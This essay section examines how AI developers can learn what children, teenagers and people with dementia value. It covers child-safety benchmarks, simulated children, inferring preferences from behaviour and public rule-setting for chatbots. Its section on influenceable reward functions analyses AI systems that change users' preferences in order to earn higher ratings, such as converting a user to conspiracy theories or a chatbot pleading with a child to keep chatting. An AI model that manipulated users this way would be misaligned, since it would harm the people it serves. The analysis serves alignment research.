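Experts can answer some of these questions well. A clinical psychologist knows more than most 15-year-olds about which replies make an eating disorder worse. But the commitment not to condescend depends partly on what teenagers find condescending, which an expert can only predict. The principles also call for extra care when a teenager asks the model to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. Adults and teenagers may disagree about what is unsafe and what is merely private, and here too an expert can only predict what teenagers think.

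In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The rating is evidence of how closely ChatGPT's behaviour matches OpenAI's promises, but not of whose values those promises express.

### Who judged the answers in two child-safety benchmarks

Researchers also use proxies to decide what counts as a good answer to a child, as in two recent benchmarks, each a fixed set of prompts with a method of scoring the answers. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), from the University of Michigan, introduces KIDBench, which tests how models respond to children aged 7 to 11. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), from the company Handshake AI, covers both children who confide in AI and people who use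 AI to harm children.

| | KIDBench | CAREBench |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompts | 500 questions that researchers wrote after reading online posts by parents, teachers and childcare workers | 500 prompts that language models generated and researchers filtered |
| People who judged answers | An expecting parent, a parent and a non-parent, plus three people from each of four countries for cultural fit | 30 parents and a clinical psychologist |
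| Specialists who reviewed material | A child psychologist and a reviewer trained in psychology | The same clinical psychologist and a child-safety practitioner |
| Automatic judge | One language model with a written rubric | Three language models, weighted to match the human judgements |
| Children who judged answers | None reported | None reported |

The questions in KIDBench reached the researchers through adults, so they are unlikely to include worries that children don't mention to adults. An expecting parent, a parent and a non-parent compared 90 pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that they thought was better for a child. It is reasonable to ask adults what is in a child's best interest, but their choices don't show which answer a child would prefer.

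CAREBench is less clear about whose perspective its judges took. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues write that they asked annotators to take the perspective of the people at risk, but also that parents first rated each answer "from the perspective of a parent". The difference hardly matters for a request to help groom a child, but the two perspectives could lead to opposite verdicts on a reply to a lonely 14-year-old.

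Parents also disagreed among themselves. When a second parent rejudged 30 of the prompts, the two agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.525. In 120 side-by-side comparisons, they picked opposite winners 17.5% of the time. The researchers tuned the automatic judge to match the human verdicts and used it to grade seven models. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. A small panel's views can thus affect how developers compare models that millions of children use.

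The two benchmarks treat refusals differently. The CAREBench judge accepted a flat "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" 99.9% of the time. One of the benchmark's prompts comes from a child whose parents have taken away their phone, and who begs the chatbot not to pull away. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues intend the benchmark to catch only answers that go too far, and recommend using it alongside other tests. In KIDBench, refusing without guidance counts as a failure, and the judge found this failure in 83.8% of answers to prompts about self-harm. The two teams could have asked older children, with suitable safeguards, how a flat refusal feels to someone who is upset.

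### Language models that play children

For longer conversations, Arif and colleagues replaced the child with a language model as well. They told the model to speak as a child aged 7 to 11 and gave it a scenario and a goal. In one scenario, the child has heard older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase and keeps innocently asking what it means. Each conversation lasted five rounds. Because models sometimes refuse to act out sensitive scenarios, the researchers altered the model playing the child to suppress refusals, and found no refusals in a check of 500 messages.

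Three people then judged 100 of the simulated child's questions. They rated 70% clearly child-like, 26% child-like with minor problems, and 4% not child-like. Nobody gave the same scenarios to children, so these ratings don't show that real children would have asked the same questions.

That may be good enough for testing a model. No researcher should ask a real eight-year-old to press a chatbot for sexual explanations, and the simulated conversations showed that some models' answers got worse over several rounds. But a simulated child's plausible questions are not evidence of what children value, and Arif and colleagues don't use them that way.

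Language models learn largely from text that adults wrote, including adults' ideas about children. They can probably reproduce concerns that adults have noticed, but developers ask children partly to learn about those that adults have missed. A model may also keep giving the typical answer. In the design sessions, a boy defended a button that would sometimes mislead people, an idea that a simulated group might never produce.

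A large number of simulated children doesn't solve this problem. The formula for effective sample size shows why. If 1,000 simulated children come from one model and the resemblance between their answers, ρ, is 0.5, the effective sample is:

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 2

The value of ρ is illustrative, but any substantial resemblance has a similar effect. Varying the ages and personalities in the instructions might reduce the resemblance, though the developer would then be choosing how children differ.

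Evaluation can also become circular. Arif and colleagues trained a model to answer children, using rewards from a second model that had learned to imitate the automatic judge. They acknowledge that the improvement may partly reflect agreement with that judge, so they also had people compare the answers. If simulated children also supplied the preferences, a system could score highly even if no real child had liked its answers.

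Simulated children are cheap, don't get tired and can't be harmed, so there is good reason to try out a questionnaire on them before real children see it. To justify using them for more than this, a developer could give them the toy-design task that 76 real children did, and check whether they also asked the toy if it liked them and tested whether it remembered their names. The comparison should use unpublished records, so that the model can't have learned the results in training. Even an accurate simulation would not satisfy a child's right to be heard.

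### Predicting one person's choices

A related proposal is to simulate a particular adult who can no longer decide. David Wendler, one of the researchers who tested the 1% rule, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that "all of us are pretty bad at predicting the preferences of other people". Many relatives also find the task distressing. Wendler and others have therefore proposed patient preference predictors, programs that estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. Early versions would rely on what similar people want. Wendler, the ethicist Brian Earp and colleagues have defended a newer version, in which a language model would learn from the patient's emails, posts and other writings.

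The best evidence for such predictors is that the 1% rule predicted choices as well as relatives did. But that rule used survey answers about the same choices it predicted, whereas a person's emails may never mention ventilators or how a care robot should speak to that person. Researchers could test the idea on people who can still answer. They would train a model on each person's writings and compare its predictions with the person's choices, the relatives' predictions and those of a simple population rule.

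Even a good result would leave problems with models built from a person's writing. People write for an audience, so their writing may not show what they value, and those who wrote little would get a worse model. A man with dementia may now enjoy the kind of chatty assistant he used to mock, but a model based on his past writing would still predict that he dislikes it. If a helper or prediction software composed part of a non-speaking woman's messages, her model would reflect those parts too. Children have written little, and their values are still forming.

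Relatives are cautiously positive about tools that predict a patient's preferences. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than what the patient would have chosen. Some interviewees feared that predictors might be biased against minority groups or give hospitals an excuse to deny expensive care. They also thought that relatives should decide how to use the predictions.

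### When a proxy is defensible

Proxies are easiest to defend for infants, who can't form a view about how a machine should behave. If a company makes a cot monitor that plays a soothing voice, parents and paediatricians have to decide when to play it, and the right standard is the baby's best interests. Babies' reactions are still evidence, and if babies cry longer or turn away when the voice starts, the adults should change the rule, even if it seemed sensible.

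Serious danger also justifies a best-interest judgement, even for people who can speak for themselves. A developer doesn't need to survey teenagers before directing someone with a suicide plan to emergency help, but it should find out how teenagers react to the chatbot's response. If they stop mentioning suicidal thoughts once they learn that the chatbot alerts parents, the rule may be preventing them from getting help. The developer could also ask teenagers later, when they are safe, whether the response helped. It could use their answers to change how and whom the chatbot alerts, without giving them a veto over the rule.

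In advanced dementia, relatives should try to answer as the person would, and they can prepare for this. Kinchin (2025), in *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline*, argues that researchers switch to proxies too early. She suggests "proxy calibration windows", in which the relative learns to interpret the person's preferences while the person can still report them. For example, a man with early dementia and his daughter could separately sort pictures of what an assistant might do, then compare the results. The daughter might learn that he dislikes reminders more than she thought. Kinchin presents calibration windows as a promising direction and does not report a trial.

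A standard correction would be a poor replacement for this kind of practice. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, a study of 1,330 people with dementia, people rated their own quality of life at 33.2 on average, while proxies rated it at 29.8. Adding 3.4 points to every proxy rating would correct the average but leave many individual ratings wrong. The gap between a person's rating and a proxy's own opinion also tends to widen as dementia gets worse, so a correction based on people who can still answer may be too small for those who can't. Once the man can no longer sort pictures, his daughter's answers need checking against what he does, such as whether he relaxes when the assistant speaks or reaches over to switch it off.

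A proxy is much harder to justify for everyday questions about older children, because someone can usually ask the child. Parents have legitimate views on whether a homework tutor should give the answer, and a developer should record them as parents' views. If the developer also needs a parent to predict what a six-year-old would want, it should ask that separately and then let the child try the tutor. If the child keeps pushing the tablet away, that is good evidence against a parent's prediction that the child would enjoy it.

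## Learning from behaviour while values are forming or fading

Developers can learn from the behaviour of people who can't state their values, such as a child who pushes a tablet away or a man with dementia who relaxes when an assistant speaks. This approach seems well suited to them because it needs neither words nor a proxy, but behaviour depends on habit, mood and product design as well as values. Children and people with dementia are also changing while the system learns about them, and the system may be causing some of the change.

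### The noisy-choice model

Researchers who infer what people want from what they do often treat behaviour as a noisy choice. Each option has a reward, a number for how well it serves the person. People tend to pick options with higher rewards, but not every time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a formula that, in simplified form, is:

P(a) = exp(β × r_a) / Σ exp(β × r_c)

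Here r_a is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over every option c the person could have picked. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, so P(a) is proportional to exp(β × r_a). β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what serves them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that at β = 0 they choose at random, and in the limit of infinite β they always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

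Jeon and colleagues show that the model covers much more than comparisons between two answers. Someone who switches a robot off is in effect choosing for it to do nothing more rather than continue. The child who pushes the tablet away makes a similar choice.

Suppose a companion chatbot repeatedly gives a child the chance to carry on or stop, and the child keeps chatting 80% of the time. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so:

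exp(β × gap) = 4, and gap = ln 4 / β

With β = 1, the reward for chatting is about 1.39 higher than the reward for stopping, and with β = 0.5 it is about 2.77 higher. If the developer assumes the child chooses less reliably, they must infer that the child likes chatting more to explain the same 80%.

The child's choices don't reveal which β is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers can't identify it without a calibration task in which they already know the rewards. A developer might calibrate on snack choices, but a child who reliably picks a favourite snack may still be bad at stopping a conversation at bedtime.

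*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends guessing a low β, because a high one leads to poor conclusions when people choose badly. This makes sense when a system has seen only a few choices, since a low β makes each one count for less. It doesn't help with a long record of someone choosing one option 80% of the time, where a low β only enlarges the inferred difference in value between the options. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that choices likely to reflect a bias have less influence, but somebody still has to decide which choices those are.

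A more basic problem is that, for any β above zero, the model assigns the higher reward to whichever option the person picks more often. It therefore cannot represent a child who chats 80% of the time but would be better off stopping. If the developer makes the chatbot plead with the child to stay, and the share rises to 90%, the inferred gap at β = 1 grows from 1.39 to ln 9, or 2.20, even though the child's values may not have changed. When habit or the chatbot's design drives the choice, neither 1.39 nor 2.77 measures what the child values.

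The result also depends on what a child would do after stopping. One child might play football with friends, and another might lie awake alone. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can guess wrongly about options they don't observe, which makes the inferred reward less accurate.

### Why more data does not settle it

A longer record of behaviour would not solve the problem by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions, both of which are unknown. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person acts. The child who keeps chatting might love it and be good at getting what they want, might want nothing in particular and act from habit, or might hate chatting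 and always do the opposite of what they want.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd explanations can be at least as simple as the sensible one. People rule out the absurd ones using assumptions about human beings that can't be derived from the behaviour alone. These assumptions usually work well enough between adults who live similar lives, but they are less reliable when an observer interprets a non-speaking woman's grimace or a four-year-old's silence.

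Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer one plausible set of assumptions. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, the impulsive side has a probability p of carrying straight on to the next. Once the thoughtful side has had enough, the average number of unwanted extra items is:

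p / (1 − p)

The person consumes four more items than they wanted at p = 0.8 and nine more at p = 0.9. Platform operators who mistake longer sessions for happier users would count the extra consumption as an improvement, even if they wanted to help those users.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is reasonable for an adult who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less clearly so for a seven-year-old, whose thoughtful side is still developing and may mostly reflect what a parent has said about screen time.

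Users can sometimes correct a system by refusing tempting content, though they miss some enjoyment now. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) finds, in a theoretical model, that this works only for users who look far enough ahead. The system steers everyone else towards its own goal. If the model is right, the system would probably steer young children too. In the model, users need much less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. A developer could try a large "not this" button with children, though a three-year-old who presses it may not be expressing a considered objection.

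### What young people's use of Character.AI shows

The best recent evidence on how teenagers use companion chatbots comes from what they say themselves. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied the official Discord community of Character.AI, a service where people create characters and chat with them. They analysed 4,172 introductions, as well as 148 other posts by under-18s, mostly written between December 2024 and March 2025. Half of the people who introduced themselves gave an age of 13 to 17, and about a third gave no age.

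The researchers identified three motives for using the characters. Some young people wanted comfort, such as before an exam. Others wanted to invent stories or see what they could get away with. The third motive was to work through relationships and try out identities, and some teenagers made characters based on themselves, an annoying sister or friends who left them out. One 14-year-old used characters for role play, venting and causing chaos.

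Conversations that look alike can serve different purposes. One teenager who talks to a cruel character may be writing a horror story, and another may be rehearsing how to answer a bully. A system that learned from the chat logs alone might conclude that both teenagers like cruelty, or block both conversations.

Long conversations can also include behaviour that the user dislikes. Several young people complained that characters turned romantic without being asked, even when the user was playing the character's sibling. One wrote that "in a perfect world the bots would not want to date you". Someone who only counted messages would miss this objection, and might even mistake the user's attempts to get the story back on track for interest.

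Blake and colleagues could not see the conversations, so they don't know whether people used the characters in the ways they said they did. The most enthusiastic users are more likely to join a Discord community, and some users may have kept romantic or distressing chats to themselves. The researchers also inferred people's motives from their posts and did not interview anyone. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, so those users can no longer use the service in the form the study describes.

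In a poll that members organised, 57% of about 4,000 voters chose 17, the oldest age reported, as the minimum age for using Character.AI unsupervised. The voters' ages are unknown, and adults who disliked the service's content filters had their own reasons for wanting children to leave, so the result may not show a conflict between what young users do and what they think is right.

Blake and colleagues suggest that AI systems should respond to why a young person is chatting as well as to what they type. This aim is sensible, but it makes the inference harder. They acknowledge that a teenager may switch motives within one conversation and that nobody yet knows how to tell healthy experimentation from a problem. Asking "Is this for a story?" would sometimes be more reliable than guessing.

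### When the system changes the person

So far, the person's preferences have been hard to read but separate from the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They give each person a "cognitive state", θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what the system does. An action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the person:

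T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after the system takes action a. The person's rating of that step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can rate the same step differently at different times. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of behaving is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later one at +100. Over three steps, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, against his original wishes.

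Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give such a system. Each fails in at least one setting.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more reason to change him |
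| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system gets no credit for helping them develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the system can do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | The system may choose clickbait, and is less capable |
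| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become must find the system at least as good as no system | Often only doing nothing passes |

ParetoUD also requires that no other acceptable behaviour would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

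Judging by the person's starting values can also harm them, though it may look safe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his starting values encourages him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, however unhappy he is. The researchers also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's unhealthy ways of thinking and keeps encouraging them.

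Shortening the planning horizon is not a general solution either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no time for slow manipulation, but it can still choose clickbait, which pleases the user now and disappoints them later. A system with a longer horizon can account for that disappointment, but it also has time to increase its reward by changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where the change is permanent, maximising real-time reward favours changing the person over a long enough horizon whenever the changed person would give higher average ratings.

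These invented examples show that each of the eight objectives can fail, so none is safe everywhere, but they do not show how often each would fail. The problem remains even when the researchers assume that the system knows exactly how the person would judge everything in every state, so better measurement alone would not remove it.

The formal model also can't distinguish manipulation from education, so that judgement has to come from outside the mathematics. A six-year-old might hate the first reading lesson, come to love books, and then be glad that somebody insisted. The numbers could be identical to those in Bob's conspiracy-theory example, yet most people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable.

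Several of the objectives are harder to use with children. A baseline without the system is difficult to define for a child who has had AI in toys and lessons since nursery. Unanimity is also harder to reach, because a six-year-old could become many more kinds of person than a sixty-year-old could. A homework tutor might fail ParetoUD because just one of the teenagers the child could become would resent having done the homework.

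### A reply that limits influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that AI systems will influence people whatever developers do, so the task is to govern that influence. They distinguish the system's actions from the way designers let people interact with it, including how it frames options and asks questions. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to values, and limit what the system may do to those preferences.

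One limit caps the conflict between the layers (a person's wants, goals and values). The developer measures this conflict at each step and forbids the system to let the sum over time exceed a chosen total. This could stop a companion chatbot from feeding a want that undermines a child's friendships. But inner conflict is also part of growing up. A 13-year-old who starts to doubt her family's views may be torn for years, and this limit could give the system an incentive to calm her down.

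Another limit requires the person's final self to endorse what happened. This has the same weakness as final reward, since a system can pass by changing the person into someone who approves. Kanwal and Tran add a limit against manipulation, which helps only as far as the developer can define manipulation. They present the framework as a starting point, and someone would still have to set every threshold.

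*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation also treats people as static when it aims at their current inferred preferences. An assistant could, for example, keep acting on preferences it inferred when a child was nine, even after those preferences have changed.

### Children and the adults they may become

In *What Is a Child?* (1999), Tamar Schapiro describes childhood as a predicament that people have to work their way out of. Following Kant, she argues that adults have a settled standpoint from which to decide between competing impulses, which children still lack. She compares a child to a country without a constitution, where factions compete and none has the authority to speak for the whole. She concludes that adults may overrule children, but must also help them develop a standpoint of their own and avoid hindering that development.

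Schapiro sees play as one way children do this, by trying out selves before they have one of their own. This account fits the teenagers who built copies of themselves on Character.AI. It is also a reason not to treat play as a record of children's values, since a boy who plays a villain is trying out the role.

Her account seems too strong if it implies that young children have no values. Children aged seven to nine wrote consistent rules about kindness for their talking toys, and many adults have inner conflicts too. Her account works better if children gain authority over some areas before others, which it allows. A ten-year-old might then have nearly the final say on how an AI tutor should speak to her, but not on whether it should keep her data for life.

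In his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some adult rights "in trust". A baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who injured the baby's legs would already violate the baby's right to walk there later. Similarly, adults wrong a child if they close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them.

Developers can use this as a test. A chatbot that recommends the same kind of story every day narrows a child's taste, but the child can recover. A permanent profile that labels her anxious at eight and still shapes what she sees at eighteen is much closer to what Feinberg meant.

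The philosopher Claudia Mills objected that no upbringing can keep every future open. A child who spends hours at the piano has less time for football, and one who samples everything may never learn to care deeply about anything. This objection defeats the idea of maximising options, but not the more modest rule of avoiding changes that are hard to reverse unless there is a strong reason for them.

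Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about people whose decisions will change what they value. In one example, a woman chooses between police work and conservation, each of which would alter her priorities. He argues that she should give weight to her past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest weighted total.

His method runs into trouble if a developer uses it for a child. Imagine a lonely 13-year-old and two companion chatbots, one that always agrees with her and one that encourages her to see other people. She rates them 8 and 5 now. At 18 she would rate whichever one she had grown up with, giving the agreeable one 9 or the other one 7. With equal weights:

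Agreeable: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

Encouraging: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6

The agreeable chatbot wins partly because it shaped the 18-year-old who judges it, much as the AI system shaped Bob. Pettigrew was writing about people who choose for themselves and live with the result. A company that sets the weights for millions of children has no comparable authority, and it may earn more from one answer than the other.

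Feinberg's test gives developers the most practical guidance of the three, because they can apply it without predicting which adult the child will become. But it needs Schapiro's addition, because an assistant that left every option open while making all of a child's decisions would leave her badly prepared to choose among those options.

### Earlier wishes and present values in dementia

In dementia, the person's earlier views are on record. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or being comfortable, from critical interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes their life good. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy with her simple routines. Dworkin argued that if, years earlier, she had formally refused life-saving treatment in the event of dementia, respecting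 her autonomy would mean following that wish. In his view, her earlier judgement still stood because she could no longer judge her life as a whole.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska replied that people can value things without seeing their life as a whole. Someone who values something, rather than just wanting it, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it or ties their self-respect to it. Dr B, one of her cases, had Alzheimer's disease but took pride in helping a psychologist with his research and looked down on the games at his day centre. He might have needed others to plan and organise for him, but he could still supply the values that their plans should serve. Jaworska is more open to Dworkin's conclusion for people who have lost even this capacity.

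The difference matters when a widower with dementia asks an assistant where his wife is. He always hated being lied to, but hearing "she's at the shops" calms him, and the truth makes him grieve again. On Dworkin's view, the man's earlier commitment to honesty takes priority over his present comfort. On Jaworska's view, the developer should find out whether he still values the truth. If he is insulted when he catches a carer lying, he probably does, even if he can't explain why. If nothing suggests that he still cares, his comfort counts for more.

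Not every earlier opinion has this weight. A man who used to mock chatty assistants and now enjoys one has probably changed his taste, and even Dworkin's view gives no clear reason to take the assistant away from him.

Dworkin's position has the advantage of relying on wishes that the person worked out while able to. But Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that people who write such wishes may know little about life with dementia. Jaworska's position avoids this problem but depends on observers who can tell valuing from wanting, and relatives may mistake tiredness for pride or shame. Jaworska's is the better guide for an assistant's everyday behaviour, because a carer who misreads the man can change the setting the next day. Dworkin's is stronger for irreversible decisions, such as letting a company keep recordings of a man who had always guarded his privacy.

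Jaworska's distinction is also useful with young children. A four-year-old's outrage at the suggestion that taking turns doesn't matter, when she usually insists on it, is better evidence of a value than her wish for a longer turn. The comparison is limited because the man with dementia has an earlier self whose wishes others can look up, while the adult the child will become doesn't exist yet and depends partly on what the system does.

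### Finding a value or helping to form it

If asking can change people, an interviewer may help create the value they record. Even adults form some preferences while answering, and their moral judgements change too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked adults which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases across several sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the case was difficult.

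Some of these adults seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer facts about the patients. Others varied in ways that looked random. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should respect a change that comes from reflection but ignore one that comes from tiredness. They add that a developer can't tell which is which from the choices alone.

Elicitation often both finds values and helps to form them. Suppose an interviewer asks a nine-year-old whether a homework tutor should tell her teacher when she gets stuck. She may already hate it when people tell on her, and the interviewer can discover that. She has probably never considered a general rule for tutors, so she forms her answer during the conversation. A developer can be more confident in her dislike of being told on than in the rule she gives.

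A value that forms during an interview can still be the child's own. Adrian's worry about his robot bodyguard came up while he was explaining the design, and no adult suggested it. If an adult had asked "Aren't you afraid it would hurt you?" and he had said yes, his answer would be much weaker evidence that the worry was his own.

This suggests that an interviewer can ask for a reason, describe what would happen next, or raise a case that conflicts with the child's answer, as long as they would do the same if the child had said the opposite. They should not argue for a conclusion, show relief at the answer they wanted, or keep asking until the child's answer changes, especially as preschoolers tend to switch when an adult asks again. They can stop at "I don't know". An interviewer who works for the company that makes the chatbot should be even more careful, since the company has an interest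 in the answer.

The interviewer should record the child's first answer, the follow-up questions and the final answer. A few weeks later, a different adult should ask again without the follow-up questions. If the child returns to the first answer, the change probably came from the interviewer. If the child keeps the final answer and can apply it to a new case, the interviewer can reasonably treat it as the child's own for now. Keeping the child's future open also requires that answers expire, so that what a girl says at nine doesn't govern her assistant at fourteen.

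How hard an interviewer can fairly press depends on how the person is able to respond. A sixteen-year-old can argue back and may enjoy it. Someone in the early stage of dementia may want searching questions, because this is the last good chance to work out wishes that others will follow later. In the advanced stage, the same questions are likely to cause distress without leading to a more considered view, so the interviewer should offer a choice, watch the reaction and not press further. The interviewer may need to ask a non-speaking adult the same question several times to be sure of understanding the answer, and should explain that this is why.

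## Turning what people express into rules for AI

Before developers can use what a nine-year-old says about tutors in an interview to train a model, somebody has to decide which remarks matter, combine them with other people's, and write an instruction that the model can follow. Developers and researchers have tried this with adults, starting from votes on proposed rules, rankings of answers, or interviews about people's own choices.

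### Voting on rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The invitation went only to adults, though a ten-year-old could understand it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the answers became a constitution.

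The 1,002 participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants then used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates but would be too tiring for many eight-year-olds.

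Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant suggestions and statements too poorly worded to understand, which left 275. They rewrote statements where they could, so "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about AI and its users. A child's "no telling" would also need rewriting, and the moderator would have to guess who mustn't tell whom.

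The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike (here, two), estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies those chances together. A statement that one group supports and the other rejects therefore scores badly, however large the first group is. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which is equivalent to about 85% support in each group if both support a statement equally.

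Finally, they merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model applies these instructions to pairs of answers, and its choices replace annotators' judgements about harm.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on answers that are easy to understand, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. It also favoured the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", while Anthropic's version had no specific focus on accessibility. A general sample of adults had noticed something the developer left out. But the researchers did not recruit by disability, so the principle may reflect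 other people's goodwill more than what disabled people want from a chatbot.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other in all nine categories tested, including disability, and did about as well on maths and language. It also explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers suggest that the accessibility principle may explain a larger fall in disability bias. It may, but bias fell in every category, and comparing two whole constitutions can't isolate the effect of one principle. The researchers also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

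### Inferring rules from rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts instead of voting on rules. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their ranking, in their own language if they preferred. Participants had to be able to read English, and that requirement alone would exclude most six-year-olds.

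To find out where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the document fits public opinion, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, and the model might have agreed with people for that reason.

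OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the document, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to take account of indirect suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. Children often express themselves indirectly, so a developer working with them has good reason to use the slower, researcher-led method.

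OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes, and risks that don't show up in a single conversation, such as mass political persuasion. They adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by the AI news site LLMBase, mentions updated guidelines on political content. Public input is less likely to change OpenAI's highest-ranked rules, which users and other companies can't override.

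OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone could approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so it never learned whether it had understood their views correctly. In a later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

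The most useful feature of this method for children is that participants respond to cases while someone else drafts the rules. An eight-year-old who doesn't understand "respect user privacy" may be able to watch two acted-out conversations and point to the one that went wrong.

### Interviews and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) think that neither rankings nor votes capture values well. They point out that some statements from Anthropic's process, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", are too vague to guide a model. They also argue that popularity and consensus scores don't account for the situations in which a value applies, and favour average opinion over what people learn from experience.

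The participants were 500 Americans recruited through Prolific, which accepts only adults. Each chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask. One was from a parent whose 10-year-old son spent his time on the computer instead of doing homework, so adults were deciding what should matter in advice about a child.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. If someone gave a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protects, when the person had acted on it, or whom they admired for living that way. It used the answers to write a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. One card about honesty, for example, included openings to let the other person share what they know. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants got a card.

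Next, participants read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a character moves from one card's value to another's, and judged whether the character had become wiser. If most of them said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, the moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

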